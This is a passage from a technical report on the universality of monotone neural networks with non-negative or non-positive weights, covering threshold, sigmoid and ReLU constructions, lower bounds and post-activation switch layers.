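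The same construction works in electrical circuits. In *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements*, van Waarde, Scellier and Nguyen (2026) studied circuits of resistors and diodes whose inputs and outputs are voltages. Raising an input voltage never lowers an output, and raising all inputs by one volt raises every output by one volt. Using smooth approximations of minima and maxima, they proved that such circuits can approximate every continuous function with these two properties. The minimum of two voltages is one such function, but their sum is not, because it rises by two volts when both inputs rise by one.

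A min-max network is not a non-negative network in the sense used here, because a maximum or minimum over many values is not a one-variable activation applied to a weighted sum. The earlier formula $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ computes a maximum with ordinary units, but one of its weights is negative. Sill's theorem therefore leaves open how many layers of ordinary units a non-negative network needs.

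### One hidden layer for each input

Daniels and Velikova proved that $d$ hidden layers are enough for $d$ inputs. Their theorem is about sigmoid units, but the network in the proof uses threshold units, as Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe note in *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021). A sufficiently steep sigmoid can approximate a threshold.

The proof builds $f$ up from its levels. If $f$ is positive, then

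$$f(x)=\int_0^\infty H(f(x)-v)\,dv.$$

At a point where $f(x)=3$, for example, the integrand is 1 for $v$ up to 3 and 0 above 3, so the integral is 3. A finite sum over closely spaced levels approximates the integral. For each level $v$, the network needs a unit that outputs 1 when $f(x)\ge v$ and 0 otherwise, and that unit's output weight is the positive gap between levels.

When $f$ has one input and is strictly increasing, the condition $f(x)\ge v$ is the same as $x\ge f^{-1}(v)$, which a single threshold unit can compute. This gives the same staircase as before, with steps of equal height if the levels $v$ are evenly spaced.

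With two inputs, the condition compares one input with a function of the other. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ on the square $[1,2]^2$. Then

$$x_1x_2\ge v\quad\text{exactly when}\quad x_2-\frac{v}{x_1}\ge0.$$

The expression $-v/x_1$ is negative but increases with $x_1$, so a staircase in the first hidden layer can approximate it with non-negative weights and a negative bias. A second staircase in that layer approximates $x_2$, and a unit in the second hidden layer adds the two and applies the threshold. Small errors in the staircases move the boundary of each level only slightly.

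The general case repeats this step. Runje and Shankaranarayana, who reproduce the proof, start with a smooth, strictly increasing $f$. Solving $f(x)=v$ for the last input gives $x_d=g_v(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})$. The function $g_v$ decreases in each of its inputs, because raising any of them lowers the $x_d$ needed to reach level $v$. So $-g_v$ is an increasing function of $d-1$ inputs, and by induction a non-negative network with $d-1$ hidden layers can approximate it. One more hidden layer adds $x_d$ to this approximation and applies the threshold.

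Smooth, strictly increasing functions can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box as closely as we like, so the restriction to them loses no generality. Averaging the monotone function over small shifts makes it smooth and keeps it monotone, and adding a small multiple of $x_1+\dots+x_d$ makes it strictly increasing.

### Three hidden layers for any number of inputs

Daniels and Velikova's construction needs ten hidden layers for ten inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman found one that needs only three, whatever the number of inputs. Their construction first fits a finite monotone data set exactly. A data set is monotone if, whenever one data point is below another in the coordinatewise order, its target value is no larger.

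One example has five points in the plane, listed by increasing target value: $p_1=(0,0)$ with value 0, $p_2=(2,0)$ with 1, $p_3=(0,2)$ with 2, $p_4=(1,1)$ with 4 and $p_5=(2,2)$ with 5. No non-negative network with one hidden layer can fit them, because the values at (1, 1) and (0, 0) add up to 4, while those at (2, 0) and (0, 2) add up to 3.

The first hidden layer has one unit for each coordinate of each data point, ten in all. Each unit outputs 1 if the input is at least as large as the data point in that coordinate, and 0 otherwise. The two units for $p_4$, for example, are $H(x_1-1)$ and $H(x_2-1)$.

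The second hidden layer has one unit $A_i$ for each data point. This unit adds the outputs of the two first-layer units for $p_i$ and equals 1 only if both are 1, so $A_i=1$ exactly when $x\ge p_i$.

The third hidden layer also has one unit per data point,

$$B_i=H(A_i+A_{i+1}+\dots+A_5-1).$$

$B_i$ outputs 1 when $x$ is at or above at least one of the points $p_i,\dots,p_5$. The output weight of $B_i$ is the increase in target value from $p_{i-1}$ to $p_i$, so $B_2$ to $B_5$ have weights 1, 1, 2 and 1. The weight of $B_1$ is 0, the target value at $p_1$.

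| Input | $A_1,\dots,A_5$ | $B_1,\dots,B_5$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| (2, 2) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 |

Without the third hidden layer, the output would have to combine the $A_i$ directly. Fitting the three middle points would then require weights of 1, 2 and 4 on $A_2$, $A_3$ and $A_4$. All three units are active at (2, 2), so the output there would be at least 7 instead of 5. The third layer prevents this double counting by making the units always switch on in the same order.

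Between data points, the network outputs the largest target value among the data points at or below the input. The data points below (1.5, 1.9) are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the output there is 4.

For $n$ data points with $d$ coordinates, the three hidden layers have $dn$, $n$ and $n$ units, or $(d+2)n$ in total. If some target values are negative, the only change required is a negative output bias.

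The extra layers are needed only because some points are incomparable. If every two data points are comparable, one hidden layer is enough, although Mikulincer and Reichman use two. Each point then exceeds the previous one in some coordinate, so a single threshold unit on that coordinate outputs 0 before that point and 1 from it onwards. These units already switch on in order, as the $B_i$ do.

### From a grid to the whole cube

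Mikulincer and Reichman approximate a continuous monotone function $f$ on the unit cube by applying the construction to the values of $f$ on a fine grid. Sill's argument with the corners of a cell then bounds the error between grid points. The network and $f$ are both monotone and agree at the corners $s^-$ and $s^+$, so at any $x$ in the cell both lie between $f(s^-)$ and $f(s^+)$. An unrestricted network that matches $f$ on the grid can be arbitrarily far from $f$ between grid points.

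Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. The diagonal of a cell with side $\varepsilon/(L\sqrt d)$ has length $\varepsilon/L$, so $f$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$ within the cell. Counting the grid points gives a network with

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

units. For $d=2$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $4\times200=800$. For ten inputs with the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$, it is about $10^{16}$. The formula ignores rounding. In the plane it assumes 14.14 grid points along each axis, and rounding up to 15 gives 900 units.

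Two small changes reduce the number of units. The network's output is never above the target and at most $\varepsilon$ below it, so raising the output bias by $\varepsilon/2$ halves the error, and a grid twice as coarse is then enough. Many first-layer units can also be removed as duplicates, because grid points in the same row or column share a coordinate. With both changes, ten inputs still require about $2\times10^{12}$ units. Some monotone targets require exponentially many units in a threshold network with non-negative weights, but not in an unrestricted network.

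### Why two hidden layers are not enough for three inputs

Mikulincer and Reichman left open whether two hidden layers are enough, and in 2025 Sartor and colleagues still gave three as the best-known bound for threshold networks. Two hidden layers are enough for two inputs, by Daniels and Velikova's construction, but not for three or more, as one can prove by extending the four-point argument for $\min(x_1,x_2)$.

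Take the six points

$$p_1=(0,2,4),\quad p_2=(2,4,0),\quad p_3=(4,0,2),$$
$$q_1=(1,7,3),\quad q_2=(3,1,7),\quad q_3=(7,3,1).$$

Each $p_j$ exceeds each $q_k$ by at least 1 in some coordinate, so a continuous monotone function $T$ can equal 1 at all the $p_j$ and 0 at all the $q_k$. For example, let $s_j(x)$ be the largest amount by which any coordinate of $x$ falls below the same coordinate of $p_j$, or 0 if none does, and let $T(x)=\max(0,\,1-\min_j s_j(x))$.

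For any unit in the first hidden layer, the sum of its outputs at the three $q_k$ is at least as large as the sum at the three $p_j$. We prove this by pairing each $p_j$ with a different $q_k$ that has at least as large a weighted sum. Rotating the coordinates only renames the points, so we may assume that the weight on $x_1$ is the largest. If all the weights are 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we can rescale them to $1,s,t$ with $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1. The weighted sums are as follows.

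| Point | Weighted sum | Point | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | $2s+4t$ | $q_1$ | $1+7s+3t$ |
| $p_2$ | $2+4s$ | $q_2$ | $3+s+7t$ |
| $p_3$ | $4+2t$ | $q_3$ | $7+3s+t$ |

The sum for $p_3$ is never larger than the one for $q_3$, so we pair these two. The sum for $p_2$ is at most the one for $q_2$ if $s\le\tfrac13$, and at most the one for $q_1$ if $s\ge\tfrac13$, so we pair $p_2$ accordingly. The sum for $p_1$ is never larger than the one for $q_1$ or $q_2$, so we pair $p_1$ with whichever of them remains.

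Now consider a threshold unit in the second hidden layer that outputs 1 at all three $p_j$. Its affine part is non-negative at each of them. This affine part is a non-negative combination of first-layer units plus a bias, so its sum over the $q_k$ is at least its sum over the $p_j$, which is non-negative. The affine part is therefore non-negative at at least one $q_k$, and the unit outputs 1 there too.

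Adding the corners (0, 0, 0) and (7, 7, 7) turns this into an inequality for the whole network:

$$N(p_1)+N(p_2)+N(p_3)+2N(0,0,0)\le N(q_1)+N(q_2)+N(q_3)+2N(7,7,7).$$

It is enough to check the inequality for a single second-layer unit. A unit that outputs 1 at the origin outputs 1 everywhere, which makes both sides 5. For any other unit, the left side is the number of $p_j$ at which it outputs 1. If that number is one or two, the term $2N(7,7,7)$ is large enough. If it is three, the unit also outputs 1 at one of the $q_k$, which adds the 1 still needed on the right side.

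For the target $T$, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2. If a network has uniform error $e$ on the cube $[0,7]^3$, then $3-5e\le2+5e$, so $e$ is at least 1/10. The same bound holds for other non-decreasing activations, because on finitely many points any such activation equals a constant plus a non-negative combination of thresholds, so the inequality still holds.

### Feeding in each input twice

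A non-negative network can approximate functions that are not monotone if it receives both $x$ and $-x$ as inputs. Suppose that no partial slope of $f$ exceeds $L$ in size, and define a function of $2d$ variables by

$$F(u,v)=f\left(\frac{u-v}{2}\right)+\frac L2\sum_{i=1}^d(u_i+v_i).$$

As $u_i$ increases, the first term changes at a rate between $-L/2$ and $L/2$ and the second rises at rate $L/2$, so their sum never falls. The same is true for $v_i$, so $F$ is monotone. At $u=x$ and $v=-x$, the second term vanishes and $F(x,-x)=f(x)$.

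For the target $f(x)=-x$ with $L=1$, the formula gives

$$F(u,v)=-\frac{u-v}{2}+\frac{u+v}{2}=v,$$

which simply reads off the second input. For the arch $4x(1-x)$ on [0, 1], $L=4$. Moving from $x=\tfrac12$ to $x=1$ changes the pair of inputs from (½, −½) to (1, −1). Raising the first input alone increases $F$ from 1 to 1.75, and lowering the second then reduces it to 0. The arch can fall because one of the two inputs falls whenever the other rises.

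On a box, three hidden layers of threshold units can approximate $F$ as closely as we like. Every continuous function is close to a polynomial, which has bounded slopes on the box, so non-negative networks with duplicated inputs $(x,-x)$ can approximate every continuous function. Monotonicity no longer restricts them because $(x,-x)\le(y,-y)$ only if $x=y$, so no two different inputs are comparable.

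With sigmoid units, one hidden layer is enough. A unit with weight 2 on $x_1$ and weight 5 on $-x_1$ has an effective weight of −3 on $x_1$, so with duplicated inputs the effective input weights can have either sign. As explained earlier, sigmoid networks with one hidden layer remain universal if only their output weights must be non-negative. The general construction needs many more units because its grid has twice as many dimensions. For a target with two inputs, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Mikulincer and Reichman's bound rises from 800 units to about 2.2 million.

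Duplication removes the guarantee that the output is monotone in $x$, but one can duplicate only some of the inputs. A model of house prices could receive the floor area once and the year of construction twice, with opposite signs. Its predictions would never fall as the floor area rose, but they could rise and fall with the year. Runje and Shankaranarayana achieve the same effect by leaving the signs of the first-layer weights free for inputs whose influence need not be monotone.

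Non-negative ReLU networks are still not universal when they receive both $x$ and $-x$ as inputs, because their output is convex in the pair $(x,-x)$ and therefore in $x$.

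## ReLU under a sign constraint: what is lost and how it is recovered

Threshold units are convenient in proofs but hard to train, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump and gradient-based training needs a nonzero slope to adjust the weights. ReLU is the usual alternative, but ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate most monotone functions, including some simple convex ones.

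### Every output is convex

Suppose every unit in some layer computes a convex function of the network's input. The next layer takes a weighted sum of these functions with non-negative weights and adds a bias, so the result is convex. ReLU takes the larger of this result and 0, and the maximum of two convex functions is convex. The first hidden layer applies ReLU to affine functions, which are convex, so the network is convex at any width and depth.

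This rules out $\sqrt x$ on [0, 1], the example that Mikulincer and Reichman give. The point ¼ lies a quarter of the way from 0 to 1, so a convex $N$ satisfies

$$N(\tfrac14)\le\tfrac34N(0)+\tfrac14N(1).$$

If $N$ has uniform error $e$, the left side is at least $\tfrac12-e$ and the right side is at most $\tfrac34e+\tfrac14(1+e)=\tfrac14+e$, so $e\ge\tfrac18$. The line $x+\tfrac18$ achieves this error because $\sqrt x-x$ stays between $0$ and $\tfrac14$. Therefore, no non-negative ReLU network approximates $\sqrt x$ better than this line.

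The same reasoning gives the best convex approximation to any continuous function $f$ on an interval. Let $c$ be the largest convex function that never exceeds $f$, and let $G$ be the largest gap between $f$ and $c$. If a convex function $N$ has error $e$, then $N-e$ is convex and never exceeds $f$, so it never exceeds $c$. Therefore $f-e\le N\le c+e$, which gives $G\le2e$. The error of a convex approximation is thus at least $G/2$, and $c+G/2$ achieves this bound.

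Runje and Shankaranarayana trained non-negative ReLU networks with one hidden layer to fit $x^3$ on [−1, 1] and found no significant improvement when they went from 2 hidden units to 32. Here $c$ follows the line $(3x-1)/4$ up to $x=\tfrac12$ and $x^3$ from there on. The largest gap between $x^3$ and $c$ is ½, at $x=-\tfrac12$, so every such network has an error of at least ¼.

Convexity is the only additional restriction when there is one input, though there is a further one with two inputs. The one-input construction that joins points with straight segments uses the first slope and the later changes in slope as output weights, and these are all non-negative for a monotone convex target.

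### Slopes that never fall

The target $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is both monotone and convex. Its slope with respect to $x_1$ is 1 at (0.5, 0.2), where $x_1$ is the larger input, but 0 at (0.6, 0.9), even though both inputs are higher there. In a non-negative ReLU network, no slope can fall when both inputs rise.

The slope of the network with respect to $x_1$ is a sum over all the paths from $x_1$ through the hidden layers to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and nothing otherwise. Because the weights are nonnegative, no contribution is negative. Raising the inputs also never lowers the weighted sum at any unit, so active units stay active and others may become active. The slope therefore cannot fall as the inputs rise.

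Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, call this property an *isotonic gradient*. A function's gradient is the list of its slopes with respect to each input, and it is isotonic if, whenever $x\le y$, each slope at $x$ is at most the corresponding slope at $y$. (At a kink, where a convex function has a range of possible slopes, they compare the sets of possible gradients.) For a smooth function, the condition means that all second partial derivatives, including the mixed ones, are non-negative.

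With one input, a smooth function has an isotonic gradient exactly when it is convex. With two inputs, neither property implies the other. Bakaev and colleagues give an example of each case. The function $(x_2-x_1)^2$ is convex, but its mixed second derivative is −2, so its gradient is not isotonic. The function $x_1x_2$ has an isotonic gradient but is not convex. Non-negative ReLU networks cannot approximate either function arbitrarily well on the unit square.

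An isotonic gradient leads to a simple inequality between the corners of the square. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by the accumulated slope along the way. At each step this slope is at least as large with $x_2=1$ as with $x_2=0$, so

$$F(1,1)-F(0,1)\ge F(1,0)-F(0,0),$$

which rearranges to

$$F(1,1)+F(0,0)\ge F(1,0)+F(0,1).$$

For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. A network with uniform error $e$ must therefore satisfy $1+2e\ge2-2e$, which gives $e\ge\tfrac14$. The plane $(x_1+x_2)/2+\tfrac14$ already achieves this error, so hidden units cannot reduce it.

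On the corners, the maximum is the logical function OR and the minimum is AND. A single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, computes AND exactly. Every non-negative ReLU network misses OR by at least ¼ on at least one corner, although thresholding $x_1+x_2$ at ½ classifies the corners correctly. Threshold networks with non-negative weights can compute OR exactly, because a threshold unit's output can stay the same when a second input turns on.

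In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), Helmbold and Long had already proved the inequality for all rectangles and all continuous, convex, non-decreasing activations with at most finitely many kinks. Functions that satisfy it are called *supermodular*. Their proof goes through the network unit by unit. Adding the same amount to a lower and a higher input raises a unit's weighted sum by at least as much for the higher input, from a starting value that is at least as high. Because the activation is convex and non-decreasing, the unit's output also rises at least as much for the higher input. The inequality therefore also applies to softplus networks. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) uses the version for 0/1 inputs to show that non-negative ReLU networks cannot compute a target that contains OR on two of its inputs.

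Helmbold and Long used the inequality to explain an effect of *dropout*, a training method that randomly removes inputs and hidden units. In their smallest case, the network must output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). A network can fit both examples without negative weights by outputting half the sum of the inputs. But under dropout, the network should give nearly the same output whether one input survives or both do, as OR does. In a non-negative network, supermodularity makes the second surviving input raise the output at least as much as the first. Such networks have an expected squared error of at least 1/8, whereas wide networks with some negative weights get close to 1/10. So when the layers are wide enough, every best network has a negative weight, even though the data are monotone.

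### The average error is also bounded

An error of ¼ at one corner would matter little if the network were accurate almost everywhere else, and the positions of the network's kinks are not enough to rule this out. The kink of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ runs along the upward-sloping line $x_1=x_2$, and a non-negative ReLU network with two inputs has no upward-sloping kinks. However, Bakaev and colleagues point out that piecewise linear functions with only horizontal, vertical and downward-sloping kinks can approximate every continuous function on the unit square, so they used the isotonic gradient instead.

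For inputs spread evenly over the unit square, every convex piecewise linear function with an isotonic gradient differs from $\max(x_1,x_2)$ by more than 1/2048 on average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error. In the box where $x_1$ is between ¼ and ½ and $x_2$ is below ¼, the maximum equals $x_1$, so the function's slope with respect to $x_1$ must be at least $1-512\varepsilon$ somewhere. In the box where $x_1$ is between ½ and ¾ and $x_2$ is above ¾, the maximum equals $x_2$, so the same slope must be at most $512\varepsilon$ somewhere. Every point in the second box is at least as large in both coordinates as every point in the first, and an isotonic gradient cannot decrease when both coordinates increase. Therefore $1-512\varepsilon\le512\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon\ge1/1024>1/2048$.

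The corner inequality gives a much larger constant. It holds for every rectangle, so for $a$ and $b$ between 0 and ½,

$$F(a+\tfrac12,b+\tfrac12)+F(a,b)\ge F(a+\tfrac12,b)+F(a,b+\tfrac12).$$

For the maximum, the left side minus the right side is $|a-b|-\tfrac12$, which averages −⅓. The network's errors at the four points must make up this difference, so their absolute values sum to at least ⅓ on average. As $a$ and $b$ vary, each of the four points covers one quarter of the square, so the average absolute error over the whole square is at least 1/12, or about 0.083. The plane $(x_1+x_2)/2+0.15$ has an average absolute error of about 0.098, so this bound is close to the best possible.

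### Three conditions that are enough for two inputs but not for three

Every non-negative ReLU network computes a monotone, convex function with an isotonic gradient. Bakaev and colleagues asked whether these properties are enough to guarantee that such a network can compute a function exactly. They studied piecewise linear functions that satisfy $F(\lambda x)=\lambda F(x)$ for all $\lambda\ge0$, as every bias-free ReLU network does.

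For two inputs the answer is yes, and two hidden layers are enough. For three inputs, their counterexample is

$$F(x)=\max(0,\;x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1+x_2,\;x_1+x_2+x_3).$$

The proof represents functions as solids. The coefficients of the five linear functions, (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), are the corners of a pyramid with a square base. A bias-free network with non-negative weights builds solids from points with non-negative coordinates. A weighted sum of functions corresponds to adding scaled copies of their solids point by point, and ReLU corresponds to joining a solid to the origin. A function's gradient is isotonic exactly when no coordinate rises while another falls along any edge of its solid, which is true of the pyramid.

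The pyramid is a sum of solids only when each one is a shifted and scaled copy of the pyramid, so addition cannot produce it from anything simpler. A ReLU must therefore have produced it, by joining the origin to a solid $Q$ that has the other four corners but lacks the origin. The part of $Q$ in the plane of the base is a polygon that a network with two inputs could build. No edge of that polygon rises in one coordinate while falling in the other, so one of its corners is at or below all its other points in both coordinates. But the polygon contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only point with non-negative coordinates at or below both is the origin. So $Q$ contains the origin, a contradiction.

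This result is about exact computation and gives no minimum error. Bakaev and colleagues leave open exactly which functions non-negative ReLU networks can compute.

Their counterexample becomes easy with a few negative weights:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_3-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)\bigr).$$

At (−1, 2, 3), for example, this gives 0 + 2 + ReLU(3 − 1 − 0) = 4, the correct value. The negative weights occur only in the combination $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, where the two minus signs preserve monotonicity. If the network can use this combination as an activation, all the weights can be non-negative.

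### A step from ReLU and its reflection

The *point reflection* of an activation $\sigma$ is $\sigma'(z)=-\sigma(-z)$, whose graph is that of $\sigma$ turned through 180° about the origin. (The prime does not mean a derivative here.) For ReLU it is

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=\min(z,0),$$

which rises up to 0 and is level from there on. It is non-decreasing like ReLU, but concave, and it saturates on the right instead of the left.

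Applying one after the other gives a function that levels off at both ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1+\min(x-1,0)\bigr).$$

This is the ramp from the beginning of the report, which needed an output weight of −1 when both units were in the same layer. Here the units are in successive layers and all weights are 1. A larger first weight makes the ramp steeper. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\min(100x,0))$ is 0 up to $x=-0.01$ and 1 from $x=0$ onwards, so it is nearly a threshold. Applying the ReLU first gives $\min(\mathrm{ReLU}(100x)-1,0)$, a similar step from −1 to 0, which the next layer's bias can shift up by 1.

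Runje and Shankaranarayana had already used reflected activations. They divided the units of each layer into three groups, which used the original activation, its reflection, and a bounded activation made from pieces of both. For ReLU, the bounded activation clips $z$ to $[-1, 1]$. They described the bounded activation as crucial for universality, since convex and concave activations alone can approximate $x^3$ but not the sigmoid.

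That is correct for one hidden layer. A convex non-decreasing unit rises at least as much from 1 to 2 as from 0 to 1, and a concave one rises at least as much from −1 to 0 as from 0 to 1. Any sum of such units with non-negative weights therefore satisfies

$$N(1)-N(0)\le\bigl(N(0)-N(-1)\bigr)+\bigl(N(2)-N(1)\bigr).$$

For the ramp, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the error on [−1, 2] is at least 1/6. Two hidden layers remove this limitation, as the exact formula for the ramp shows, and make the bounded activation unnecessary.

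### Three hidden layers with alternating saturation

Replacing every threshold unit in Mikulincer and Reichman's network with a steep ramp would double its three hidden layers to six. Sartor and colleagues proved that three hidden layers are still enough to fit any finite monotone data set. Their theorem covers networks with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations that saturate on alternating sides from layer to layer, either left, right, left or right, left, right.

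With the activations ReLU, $\min(z,0)$ and ReLU, a simple version of their construction fits the data exactly. It orders the data points $p_1,\dots,p_n$ by increasing target value. If two points have the same target value and one lies below the other, the lower one must come first. Sartor and colleagues allow any order among ties, but the construction can fail without this rule. Each point then exceeds every earlier point in at least one coordinate.

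The first hidden layer has one unit for each coordinate of each data point, which measures how far the input exceeds the data point in that coordinate. Adding the units for $p_i$ gives

$$S_i(x)=\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k-p_{i,k}),$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th coordinate of $p_i$. This sum is zero exactly when $x\le p_i$, and positive at every later data point.

In the second hidden layer, the unit for $p_i$ outputs

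$$C_i=\min(\lambda S_i-1,\,0).$$

It equals −1 when $x\le p_i$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, it equals 0 at all later data points, because the activation saturates on the right.

The third hidden layer adds up the $C_j$ of all earlier points:

$$D_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+C_1+\dots+C_{i-1}).$$

At $p_i$ and all later points, the terms $C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}$ are all 0, so $D_i=1$. At an earlier point $p_m$, the term $C_m$ is −1 and no other term is positive, so $D_i=0$. The output bias is the target value at $p_1$, and the output weight of $D_i$ is the increase in target value from $p_{i-1}$ to $p_i$.

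The five points from the previous section have target values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5. With $\lambda=1$, the network has the following values.

| Input | $C_1,\dots,C_4$ | $D_2,\dots,D_5$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
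| (2, 2) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 |

If the second layer also used ReLU, the network would be convex and could not fit these data, because the value 4 at (1, 1) is above the average of the values 1 and 2 at (2, 0) and (0, 2).

A network that fits a continuous monotone function on a fine grid then approximates it uniformly on the whole cube, by the same argument about the corners of grid cells as for threshold networks. Alternating ReLU networks with three hidden layers are therefore universal for monotone functions. Two hidden layers are not enough for three or more inputs, because the six-point argument in the previous section applies to all non-decreasing activations.

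The order right, left, right follows by symmetry. If $f$ is monotone, so is $-f(-x)$. If a network $N$ of the first type approximates $-f(-x)$ on the reflected region, then $-N(-x)$ approximates $f$ and is a network with the same weights as $N$, opposite biases and reflected activations.

Other activations only approach the required values as the weights grow, but the theorem requires only that the activation be monotone and saturate on the correct side. It therefore applies to ELU and softplus if each alternates with its reflection. The sigmoid and tanh saturate on both sides, so they need no reflection. The theorem does not cover GELU because GELU is not monotone.

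### Why non-positive weights work with plain ReLU

A network can obtain the reflected activation without using a second activation function. Consider two successive layers of weights that are all non-positive, and write them as $-U$ and $-V$, where $U$ and $V$ have no negative entries. With an activation $\sigma$ between them,

$$-V\sigma(-Ux+b)=V\sigma'(Ux-b).$$

The two layers act exactly like layers with non-negative weights and the reflected activation between them.

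A ReLU network with three hidden layers has four layers of weights, counting the output layer. If all the weights are non-positive, the network can be rewritten with non-negative weights by flipping the signs of the first and second layers together, and of the third and fourth together. To compute the same function, the activations of the first and third hidden layers must then be reflected, while the second keeps plain ReLU. The result is a non-negative network whose activations saturate on the right, left and right in turn, so it is universal for monotone functions. The network is also always monotone, because each layer of weights reverses the order of its inputs and four reversals restore it.

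The ramp provides a compact example:

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))\bigr).$$

Every weight is −1 and every bias is 1. At $x=0.4$ the three hidden units output 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, so the result is 0.4. At $x=3$ they output 0, 1 and 0, which gives 1.

Changing every weight from non-negative to non-positive turns a family that contains only convex functions into one that approximates every monotone function. Non-negative weights preserve the convexity of ReLU from layer to layer, but multiplying a convex function by a negative weight makes it concave. If the number of weight layers is odd, the output falls as the inputs rise, and negating the inputs corrects this.

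### Why these networks are hard to start training

The non-positive network is universal, but it is hard to train from the usual starting point of random weights and zero biases. The first hidden layer outputs non-negative numbers because it uses ReLU. The second multiplies them by non-positive weights, so its weighted sums are at most 0 and its outputs are all 0. The third hidden layer then outputs 0 as well. Small changes to the weights have no effect on the network's output, so gradient descent cannot update the weights until someone chooses better biases.

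Non-negative weights with sigmoids cause a milder form of the same problem. The usual implementation trains an unrestricted matrix $W$ and uses its absolute values $|W|$ as weights. Standard initialisations draw the entries of $W$ symmetrically around zero so that positive and negative terms roughly cancel, but absolute values cannot cancel. In a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, for example, a common choice draws weights uniformly between about −0.15 and 0.15, so their absolute values average about 0.077. If all 128 inputs are near ½, the weighted sum is about 4.9. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.007, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

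Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient of the output with respect to the parameters in networks with 128 units per layer, averaging over 20 random initialisations. With non-negative weights, the gradient for sigmoid networks was 0.0019 with four layers and 0.00099 with ten. For ReLU networks it grew from 3.54 to 3,311, because each layer adds up non-negative numbers that the activation does not limit. With ReLU6, which is ReLU capped at 6, the gradients were all zero in the deep network they examined.

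Bounded activations also limit what a trained network can predict outside the range of its training data. A sigmoid network eventually levels off, whereas a network of ReLUs and reflected ReLUs can continue a rising trend.

### Letting the sign of a weight choose the activation

Sartor and colleagues avoid both the sign constraint and the choice of activations with a different kind of layer. Let $W^+$ contain the positive entries of a matrix $W$, with zeros elsewhere, and $W^-$ the negative entries. The layer computes

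$$W^+\sigma(x)+W^-\sigma(-x)+b,$$

where $x$ is the list of values from the previous layer. The entries of $W$ may have any sign, and the layer is still monotone. The first term is non-decreasing because its weights are non-negative. In the second, $\sigma(-x)$ falls as $x$ rises, and multiplying by non-positive weights turns the fall into a rise.

A single weight $w$ shows what happens. If $w$ is positive, it contributes $w\,\sigma(x)$. If it is negative, it contributes

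$$w\,\sigma(-x)=|w|\,\sigma'(x).$$

The weight's absolute value multiplies either the activation or its reflection, depending on the weight's sign. With ReLU and $w=-3$, the contribution is −3 at $x=-1$ and 0 for every $x\ge0$, so it rises and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues call this layer a *post-activation switch*.

They also give a version that applies the activation after the weights, $\sigma(W^+x+b)-\sigma(W^-x+b)$. If all entries of $W$ are non-negative, the second term is the constant $\sigma(b)$, and the rest is an ordinary non-negative layer with activation $\sigma$. If all entries are non-positive, the first term is that constant, and the rest is a non-negative layer with activation $\sigma'$. The next layer's bias can absorb the constant, so networks of these layers include the alternating networks and are universal for monotone functions. Training can find a suitable arrangement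 of activations by changing the signs of the weights.

The post-activation switch also solves the problem of inactive layers. For any non-zero value $z$ from the previous layer, exactly one of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is positive. If about half the weights on $z$ are positive and half are negative, $z$ affects about half the units in the next layer, whatever its sign. In the gradient measurements above, the averages for this type of layer were 0.010 in networks with four layers and 1.259 in networks with ten, far from both extremes.

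Sartor and colleagues fitted $x+\cos x$, a monotone function that alternates between convex and concave stretches. Non-negative ReLU networks failed because they can represent only convex functions. Sigmoid networks fitted the function but learned it slowly. The switch networks learned fastest among the monotone designs and, with 256 units per layer, almost as fast as an unrestricted network. This test covers only one function of one input, but the switch design also matched or exceeded other monotone networks on five standard data sets, using PyTorch's default initialisation.

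The switch needs two matrix products per layer instead of one, although Sartor and colleagues observed no slowdown in their networks. It also leaves some dependence on initialisation, since the average output still rises slightly as the networks grow. They suggest batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers, as a possible remedy for monotone networks in general, but did not test it.

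### Leaky ReLU

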